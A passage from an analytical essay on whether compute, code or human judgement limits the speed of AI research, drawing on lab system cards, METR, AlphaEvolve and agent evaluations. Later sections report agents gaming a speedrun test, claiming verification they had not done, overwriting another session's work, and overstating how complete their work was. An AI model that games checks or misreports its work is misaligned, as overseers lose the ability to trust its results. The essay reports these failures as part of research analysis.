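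However, the headline figure is extrapolated from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations, and it depends on trends holding over another factor of 100,000. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements made after pretraining and took their estimate for better data from earlier literature. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for a large share of progress, partly because models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute.

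The Chinchilla correction also shows how expensive it can be to answer a question at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests two reasons the correction didn't come until 2022: the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required a whole set of massive runs. Writing the code for those runs was probably a small part of the cost.

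Laboratories deal with the problem by testing ideas on increasingly large models and continuing only with those that keep working. Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling, whose leader, Ted Moskovitz, says its job is to work out how to turn compute into smarter models. *Turning compute into intelligence*, published by an investment firm through Air Street Press, presents this as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company spends the compute. The runs that prepare for a final training run are called "derisking runs".

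A laboratory can run only a few tests at the top of such a ladder. If each test takes ten times the compute of one on the rung below, and the laboratory divides its compute equally among four rungs, it can run 1,000 tests at the bottom, then 100, then 10, then 1. An assistant that doubles the number of ideas the team can code might let it run 2,000 tests on the bottom rung. That would raise total experiment compute by 25 per cent and still leave only one test at the top. The team must also test each idea one rung at a time, and the waits lengthen from minutes or hours near the bottom to a week or more near the top.

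### How laboratories divide their compute

Final training runs take a small share of research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final runs of models it released. Using stock-market filings, they estimated the share for two much smaller Chinese companies at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai.

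Besides experiments, the rest includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so their share of the useful computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain, since about 40 per cent of its estimated final-run spending went on a single video model whose training compute the company did not disclose in enough detail.

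Even so, a laboratory that spends perhaps nine times as much on other R&D as on its final runs would gain little by moving compute from those runs to experiments. Serving users takes more chips away from experiments than final runs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between R&D and serving in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses the newest figures for Anthropic, which come from its stock-market filing.

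| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Roughly equal to R&D | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free access | Tom's Hardware |

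Anthropic does not disclose how much of its R&D compute goes to experiments. The 2026 figure also includes the company's own use of its model Claude. A coding agent that writes an experiment therefore draws on the same pool of chips as the experiment. Anthropic adds that customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could have sold the compute it gives to researchers.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a smaller compute budget makes experiments harder to run. It reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. This fits the compute view, but the richer companies also have larger final training runs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of experiments.

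The most direct evidence against a tight compute limit comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). It was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration.

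Training compute differs from experiment compute, however. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic's spending on R&D compute grew nearly fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. METR may have seen no bottleneck because Anthropic was buying enough compute to prevent one.

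Outsiders can't easily settle whether experiments and compute set the pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, according to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Getting more from the same compute

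Even when compute is scarce, AI can still contribute a lot if it helps researchers learn more from each chip. Forethought asked its interviewees about four ways of doing this. The table gives the speedup factors they estimated for the experimental part of a project, except in the last row, which covers the whole project.

| Change | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 | Researcher 4 | Researcher 5 |
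|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bugs | 1.3 | 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 1.05 |
| Better experiment design | 1.15 | Less than "no bugs" | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 1.1 to 1.15 |
| Smaller experiments wherever possible | 1.05 | More than "no bugs" | 10 | Massive | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| Better allocation of people and chips | 1.2 | About the same as "no bugs" | 10 to 100 | Very little | 1.05 |

These are guesses about an imaginary company, and they differ so much that an average would mean little. Two of the five expected no more than a 30 per cent gain from any single change, while another thought better allocation alone might make a project 100 times as fast.

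Reducing bugs helps least in runs near frontier scale, because smaller trials have already exposed most coding errors. In those smaller trials, the benefit may be greater than the hours saved, because a bug can also make a good idea look bad. One of Epoch AI's interviewees said that if an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the agent made a mistake.

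Smaller experiments can reveal more about large models than the hypothetical ideas A and B suggest, if researchers compare trends across several sizes. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was already visible below 10^17 operations, a tiny amount of compute by current standards. But if a method has no effect in small models, small runs give no hint of what it will do in large ones. Near the frontier, small experiments can therefore reduce the number of candidates for a large test, but they can't fully replace it.

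Stopping bad runs early does help with large experiments. If half of a team's large runs fail, and monitoring reveals each failure a fifth of the way through, stopping them then saves 40 per cent of the compute. The team can do two-thirds more runs with the same compute, and it learns about each failure sooner. Successful runs still take as long as before, and the team risks stopping an idea whose advantage would have appeared only later in training.

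**Better use of existing chips** can shorten a large run as well as free up compute for others. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to calculate one part of a Transformer, apparently made some training set-ups three times as fast, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The post, whose author claims no expertise in the subject, stresses that such gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100 per cent busy. Beam's GPUs ran at 21 per cent of peak speed in steady training, so even perfect software could not have made that run more than 4.8 times as fast with the same chips and arithmetic.

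One Forethought interviewee thought companies already used their GPUs very efficiently, especially in large-scale experiments. If so, most of the remaining waste is in smaller experiments. Reducing it could still help large-scale work, because a laboratory can reassign the chips. At OpenAI's 2024 spending levels, saving a quarter of the R&D compute outside final training runs would have freed about $1.1 billion, more than twice what the final runs cost. That would have paid for more near-frontier experiments, although each would have taken about as long as before.

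Some improvements need little training compute. One Forethought interviewee described fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of further training, as limited more by talent than by compute. Epoch AI says better data or better reinforcement learning tasks might also bring progress without being limited by compute, though the value of data could depend on scale too. Much of this work is writing software, such as reinforcement learning tasks and the programs that grade them, so faster coding shortens it directly.

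## The view that code and infrastructure set the pace

A training job that needs 20 hours of computing can take much longer to produce a result. Suppose a researcher launches one at 6 p.m. on Monday, and a mistyped file path crashes it at 8 p.m. The researcher finds the crash at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, fixes the path, and restarts the job from the beginning at 11 a.m. It finishes at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, 37 hours after the first launch, and nothing was running for 15 of those hours. If a coding agent had fixed the path and restarted the job at 8:30 p.m. on Monday, the job would have finished at 4:30 p.m. on Tuesday, 14.5 hours sooner, although the training would have gone no faster.

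People who think code and infrastructure set the pace can argue that the compute view counts too many hours like these as unavoidable run time. Most experiments are also small, and in small experiments coding takes more effort than computing, as Forethought's interviewees said. On the hypothetical four-rung ladder, 1,000 of the 1,111 tests are on the bottom rung. Large runs lose time to faults and poor software. Failures and recovery took more than 3 of the 21.9 days of Beam's pretraining. Software also determines how much of a chip's speed a run can use, so better code can shorten even the part of the cycle that seems to depend only on hardware.

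The eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed come closest to this view, since they all expected AI to speed up their work mainly by automating engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic support weaker versions of it. OpenAI describes trouble with its research infrastructure as "one meaningful bottleneck" that agents are easing, and its researchers now ask colleagues for less help with such problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegating AI development to AI systems has sped up the company's work. Neither company presents code as the only limit. OpenAI lists compute as another, and expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

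The view could also have been right in 2024 but be wrong now. If code and operations take 7 days of a 10-day cycle and agents make them five times faster, they shrink to 1.4 days, and the other 3 days become the bottleneck. The Anthropic researcher who was "no longer bottlenecked on code" may have experienced this change.

### Where assistants save time in the loop

An assistant can help at seven points in the loop, with different effects on turnaround, throughput and compute.

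| Step | Turnaround time | Throughput | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting experiment code | Shorter | Higher if chips are free | No direct saving |
| Understanding an unfamiliar codebase | Shorter, mainly early in a project | Slightly higher | Fewer runs based on a misreading of the code |
| Building evaluations and data pipelines | Shorter if the experiment is waiting for them | Higher if chips are free | Fewer runs wasted on a faulty test or dataset |
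| Diagnosing failed jobs | Shorter | Higher | Fewer idle chips and repeat crashes |
| Launching and watching runs overnight | Shorter | Higher, because chips stay busy at night | Failing runs stop earlier |
| Restarting after faults | Shorter, mainly for long runs | Higher | Less idle time on reserved chips |
| Plotting and summarising results | Shorter, usually by hours | Higher if staff time is scarce | No direct saving |

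Published accounts of whole working sessions are rare. Anthropic describes four in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. A system card is a report on a new model's abilities and risks. To show typical sessions, Anthropic picked ones that an AI grader had scored near the median for value.

In one session, a researcher who studies the internal workings of models wanted to steer a model in a new direction by altering its internal activity to change its behaviour. Claude read the existing code, answered the researcher's conceptual questions, built the new tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. It also found that a code comment was inaccurate and that an outdated access key had broken the grader. A newcomer who trusted the comment might have wasted a run on a wrong assumption.

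A researcher working alone has to write the evaluation and the experiment code one after the other. If the evaluation takes 3 days and the experiment code takes 4, the researcher needs 7 days. Handing the evaluation to an agent cuts this to 4 days, even if the agent works no faster than the researcher. A faster agent would save no more time, because the researcher still needs 4 days to write the experiment code.

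In another of Anthropic's sessions, Claude ran an evaluation it had built earlier on four saved versions of a model. The evaluation asks models to write long fiction in a user's style. Before launching the four tests, Claude had to find the code, check that it still worked, renew a login token and install a missing program. After a crash, it added code to handle the error. It also shut down its own command line by mistake, but recovered in the next step. Any of these chores could have delayed the result, though hardly any of the work was research.

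Diagnosing a failure is harder to plan for, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of this skill called CoBench. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from an earlier date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. A grader model then compares its answer with theirs. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. It also did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations on the same budget.

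An agent can save time even if it is often wrong. Suppose a person needs 3 hours to diagnose a typical failure, while an agent takes 10 minutes and is right half the time. If the person takes over whenever the agent is wrong, the average falls to 1 hour 40 minutes. If the person also needs an hour to rule out each wrong answer, the average is 2 hours 10 minutes, so the agent saves 50 minutes instead of 80.

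Watching jobs at night takes little work but saves a lot of time. If a researcher works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and a job is equally likely to crash at any hour, 15 of every 24 crashes happen outside working hours. Those crashes go unnoticed for 7.5 hours on average, so the average delay over all crashes is about 4.7 hours, even if the researcher notices every daytime crash immediately. Weekends make the average delay longer. Night monitoring mainly helps small and medium-sized experiments, since laboratories usually have alerts and on-call engineers for their largest runs.

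ByteDance's automated recovery system showed that restarting after a hardware fault often needs no AI. An agent is more useful when someone has to change the code before the job can continue, and it can also help write better recovery software. If Reflection had halved the time that Beam's pretraining lost to failures and recovery, the run would have finished more than a day and a half sooner.

Plotting takes little time by comparison, but it can determine when the next experiment starts. If a job ends at 2 a.m. and an agent has the plots ready by 2:10, the researcher can choose the next experiment at 9 a.m. instead of spending the morning on charts. An agent that also chooses the next experiment can start it before 9.

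### Making the experiment itself faster

None of these savings shortens the computing time of a healthy run, so someone who thinks compute sets the pace could accept them all and still point to the remaining hours of training. The direct reply is that code also affects how long training takes.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Every training update runs the same few kinds of kernel repeatedly, so a faster kernel shortens every update, unless the chips were waiting for something else, such as messages from other chips. Over a run of 940,000 updates, cutting each from 4 seconds to 3.9 saves about 26 hours.

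Faster kernels also avoid the limit that the critical batch size sets on speedups from adding chips, because they shorten the run with the same batch size and the same chips. Those chips are then free sooner for another experiment.

Writing fast kernels is specialised work. To multiply two large matrices, a chip splits them into tiles small enough to fit in its fastest memory, but if the tiles are too small, it has to fetch the same numbers repeatedly. The best tile size depends heavily on the chip, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), so an engineer may have to start again when the hardware changes.

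Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that searches for better programs by trial and error. Each prompt draws on a database of earlier attempts, and two language models propose new programs in response. The faster Gemini Flash supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. Automatic evaluators run and score each program before it goes into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm chooses which attempts to use in later prompts. For the matrix kernel, the score came from the measured running time, and the agent needed no description of the hardware.

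AlphaEvolve's tiling made an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* notes that the kernel speedup was measured against rules designed by experts, so the starting point was already good.

Amdahl's law explains the gap between these two figures. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19 per cent less time. If that shortens the whole run by 1 per cent, the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, and even an instant version would have saved no more than that. On a run as long as Llama 3's 54 days, a 1 per cent saving is 13 hours.

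The saving in engineering time was larger. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. This matters most for new ideas, because a new kind of layer often begins with a slow kernel, and a team may reject a sound method because the slow code makes training take too long.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 per cent. It did this by changing low-level GPU instructions, which engineers usually leave to a compiler. If attention took a fifth of each update (an illustrative figure), the full speedup would shorten the update by about 5 per cent.

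AlphaEvolve also found a better assignment rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Some machines run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have spare processors, a problem that VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources". The new rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide compute. This raises throughput across the company but doesn't speed up jobs that have already started.

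Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up training roughly fourfold for models that predict the forces between atoms. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the companies' original code. A likely reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code heavily, leaving much less to improve.

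Anthropic's tests show how much the starting point matters. In the kernel task, the score is the model's best speedup on a hard problem. In the training task, the model must speed up the training of a small language model as much as possible while the code still passes a set of correctness tests. Anthropic divides the original training time by the model's best time and averages this over about 30 attempts. In June 2026 it reran the training task for all recent models after finding a fault in the test.

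| Model | Kernel task | Training task, as first published | Training task, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | 3.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not given | 16.5 times | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 30.1 times | 30.8 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times | 42.4 times | 60.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372 times | 34.8 times | 50.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not given | None | 32.6 times |
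| Claude Mythos 5 | 431 times | None | 69.6 times |

Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup on the kernel task and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. For the training task, it equates a 4-fold speedup with 4 to 8 hours of human work. Recent models have far exceeded these speedups on both tasks. Their results depend on persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7 because it usually stopped after one extra round of optimisation, although its best attempts were almost as good.

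A laboratory can't expect speedups like these in its own training runs. If the slow and fast versions of the kernel do the same arithmetic, a 431-fold speedup means the original used less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the chip's speed. Beam's pretraining could have been sped up at most 4.8-fold. The tests are good evidence that a model can do days of optimisation work on slow code. Much research code is slow because researchers write it to find out whether an idea works, so this skill is probably more useful in small experiments than in the final run.

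Gains are also modest where people have already competed to write the fastest code. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which AI models tried to beat the record for the fastest training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Each model could use 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, but Fable cut the time by 7.6 per cent, to 1.828 seconds, by shrinking the images for part of the work.

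By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running its kernel and training tasks on new models because the scores had passed the highest human baselines. METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and found it markedly better than Fable 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 for similar tasks. METR also observed that current models are especially strong where success is easy to measure and feedback is plentiful. Kernel work fits that description closely, since a test can take seconds and the score is the measured running time.

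### Unattended loops

The same method can work on the training recipe. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a free tool that lets an agent improve the training code of a small language model on one GPU. A person writes instructions in a text file and can then leave. The agent makes a working copy of the code and trains the unmodified model to get a baseline score. It then edits the code and trains again. If the score improves, the agent saves the new version and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the last saved version and tries something else.

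Every run trains for exactly five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes this as the clever part of the design, because it makes all changes comparable. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Unlike loss per token, it doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens.

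Twelve five-minute runs fit in an hour, and 96 fit in an eight-hour night. Garry's List gives roughly 100. The real number is lower because the five minutes don't include compiling the code, measuring the score or the agent's work on the next edit. If these add 2 minutes per run, 68 runs fit in a night, and if they add 5 minutes, 48 do.

These tries form a serial chain, since the agent sees each result before choosing the next change. A person working by hand might manage four tries an hour, or 32 in a working day with no time for anything else. The agent can do twice as many overnight. Adding GPUs would allow several chains to run at once but would not lengthen any one of them.

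But five minutes on one GPU is very little training. According to VibeCodeHQ, the default model has 50.3 million parameters and processes about 524,000 tokens per update. An H100 running at 20 to 40 per cent of its peak speed would get through about 200 to 400 million tokens in a run, or 400 to 750 updates. That takes around 10^17 operations, about 30 million times fewer than Beam's pretraining. Idea B in the earlier example would fail this test every time, because its benefit grew with scale.

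The fixed time limit also favours changes that help early in training. Suppose a new layer helps the model learn more per update but makes each update take 20 per cent longer. In five minutes the model gets 17 per cent fewer updates, when every update still reduces the loss a lot. The change may therefore give a worse result here even if it would give a better one in a three-week run, where the loss has nearly levelled off by the end and a few more updates would make little difference. For similar reasons, the agent may settle on a model size that suits only five-minute runs on that particular GPU.

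Some problems don't arise in such a short run on one GPU. The GPU doesn't have to exchange messages with thousands of others, and training that becomes unstable after 100,000 updates looks fine after 500. The score measures only how well the model predicts text, so it doesn't show whether a change helps the model use tools or solve long tasks. A researcher could allow an hour per run, but then at most eight runs would fit in a night.

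Chance can also produce false improvements. Suppose none of the agent's changes has any real effect, and scores differ only because of random variation between runs. The first try has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, the second a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 68 tries, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/69 comes to about 3.8, so the agent would report about four improvements overnight even though none was real. Each lucky score also becomes the score the next change must beat, so the agent may reject some real gains. Repeating every apparent improvement with a different random seed would catch many of these errors and require only a few extra runs.

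### Bugs that look like results

A bug that lets an experiment finish with a believable but wrong number is harder to notice than a crash. Anthropic's training task had a bug of this kind. It ran on rented virtual machines without specifying the processor type, so measured training times depended partly on which machine an attempt happened to get. This affected all past runs. Keeping the processor type constant raised one model's score by 59 per cent and left others almost unchanged.

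The bug could easily have led to an overestimate of progress. Mythos 5's score of 69.6 would have looked like a 64 per cent improvement over Mythos Preview's originally published score, but the improvement was 14 per cent when both models ran on the same hardware. Anthropic found the bug in one of its regular tests, which presumably gets more scrutiny than a script an agent wrote overnight.

Agents can also score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the test. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Fable broke the intended rules both knowingly and unknowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to isolate the real speedup. This is a particular risk in an unattended loop, because the loop keeps whatever scores well and builds on it.

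Reports from agents need checking too. In another of the sessions from Anthropic's June card, a safety engineer asked Claude to run a script that translated safety test questions into six languages. Claude said that night's run had verified the work, but the code had changed since then, and the engineer had to push Claude to test the final version. Claude also overwrote a change that another Claude session had made to the same code. This risk grows as researchers run more agents at once. Anthropic's September card reports fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1, but finds that it still often presents guesses as facts when it could easily check them, and exaggerates how complete its work is.

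Hidden errors can cancel the time an agent saves. Suppose an agent cuts an experiment from ten days to eight, but one experiment in ten has an extra bug that forces the team to repeat it. Repeats then add an average of 0.8 days per experiment, which reduces the saving to 1.2 days. If one in four has such a bug, the saving disappears. This assumes that someone finds the bug before the next experiment begins. If nobody does, the team may spend weeks following up on a false result.

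## The view that human judgement and checking set the pace

People have to catch hidden errors before the team builds on them, and decide which results to follow up. In the hypothetical ten-day cycle, this analysis and review took 2 days, or 20 per cent of the time. If agents make coding ten times faster, and better software and extra chips halve queueing and running time, the cycle falls to 4.4 days and the share spent on analysis and review rises to 45 per cent.

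People who think judgement and checking set the pace can also argue that weak tests can make a team lose good ideas, which cycle time doesn't measure. Suppose a team's experiments are so small that they detect a real benefit only 30 per cent of the time, and the team drops any idea that fails once. It will discard 70 per cent of its good ideas. Faster coding lets it discard them sooner, and more compute helps only if someone realises that the experiments are too small.

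### Review as a queue

Review is a serial step, because a change can't go into the shared code until someone has approved it. Suppose one reviewer can check 10 changes a week on average. If changes arrive at random times and some take longer to check than others, a standard model of queues gives the average time from submission to approval:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of changes the reviewer can check per week and λ is the number that arrive. The formula holds only while λ is smaller than μ.

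| Changes arriving per week | Share of the time the reviewer is busy | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 per cent | 1 working day |
| 8 | 80 per cent | 2.5 working days |
| 9 | 90 per cent | 5 working days |
| 9.5 | 95 per cent | 10 working days |
| 12 | 100 per cent | Longer every week |

Checking a change takes half a day on average in every row, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Delays therefore become serious well before the reviewer's time is fully used.

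If an assistant cuts coding from 4 days per change to 2.2, the team's output rises by 80 per cent, from 5 changes a week to 9. Coding is 1.8 days shorter, but approval takes 4 days longer, so each change is ready 2.2 days later than before.

A laboratory can add reviewers or write more automatic tests, so a queue like this one needn't last. Checking becomes a lasting bottleneck only if it is hard to delegate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports over 100 hours spent analysing its agents' logs, which suggests that checking is sometimes hard to delegate. The project had five runs, including pilots, so the analysis took at least 20 hours per run on average. It was more thorough than an ordinary code review because its purpose was to find out why the agents had failed, but a laboratory that wants to trust a week of unattended research may need to do some of the same reading.

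### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Checking takes little effort when a program can do it, as it can when the task is to make a kernel faster. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such work "number-go-up tasks", which people can safely hand to an AI because anyone can measure how well the AI did. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some problems are hard to measure with a number.

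Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. A plausible reason for the gap is that verifiable tasks provide a score, which developers can use as a reward in reinforcement learning and the agent can use to choose between attempts while it works.

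If the chasm is real, Amdahl's law limits how much agents can speed up the whole research loop. Suppose tasks with a score take up half of research time. Making those tasks a hundred times faster would make the research as a whole 1.98 times as fast. The one-half figure is arbitrary, and much of the disagreement is about the true figure. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but they don't think optimising for measurable targets will produce broad, explosive progress.

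### Two research questions handed to agents

Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on a test they ran with a larger group led from Princeton University. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a conference. The group calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same problem.

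One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can be monitored for distribution shift, which occurs when new data no longer resembles its training data. The original authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set budgets large enough for a serious attempt.

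Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness. The agent had six days, including a 24-hour extension, with $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credit, and full web access. It could start subagents and ask several AI tools to review its drafts.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the results came out, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

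On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the distribution-shift paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The graders did find the literature reviews impressive, and the agents' opening hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas, but problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses.

In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three candidate methods. After 5 hours it had some encouraging results from the first method and dropped the other two. In the distribution-shift run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests on data it had artificially altered. It then argued that no detector of the kind requested could exist, and spent most of its remaining time supporting that claim. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents started with their most ambitious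 hypothesis and discarded each idea after testing it too weakly, so they were left with their least interesting one.

The agents failed to make good use of feedback. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. When one lenient outside tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave its review more weight than the stricter ones.

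The logs also contain simpler failures. Both agents forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

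These runs are unusually direct evidence for the view that judgement sets the pace. Coding was not the obstacle, the agents had money left, and the graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments rather than the number of them. The original authors used far more GPU time and took many more months, but the agents had to answer only one question from each paper.

An AI reviewer that rejects bad papers might still shorten the queue for human checking. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether theirs could do so, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

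They list many other caveats. Two papers are a very small sample, but adding more would be difficult because in-depth grading takes an expert days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't abstain, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 resets in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had simply stuck to an early conclusion.

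To check that OpenClaw wasn't to blame, the group gave the distribution-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness. This agent found a real dataset in which the distribution had shifted, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new.

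Both models are now behind the frontier. The group couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its use for frontier AI research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly. A different test suggests that newer models still fall short in ordinary professional work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

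### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research judgement into strategic taste (picking a problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to attack it). In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to tactical taste, and the best model beat the experts.

TasteVal splits the work between two roles. The Researcher, a person or a model, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 GPU and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences between their results should come from how they choose and interpret experiments.

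The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Each has a numerical score. The Researcher sees the score on one set of data after every submission, while a hidden set determines the final result. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

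The measure of efficiency, called the compute multiplier, is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

Two runs rarely finish with equal scores, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. It counts the weaker run's whole budget, but only the hours the stronger run took to reach that score. If the expert's run is weaker after 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's run is weaker after 40 hours and the expert reached the same score in 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

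Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so a model that is four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1. When a model is far from the expert level, they compare it with a slightly older or newer model and convert the result into expert units.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it needs about 17 GPU hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude.

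A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that turnaround falls by the same factor, because only time when the GPU is busy counts. The Researcher can spend any amount of time thinking between experiments, up to the 120-hour limit, and the Coder's programming time isn't counted either.

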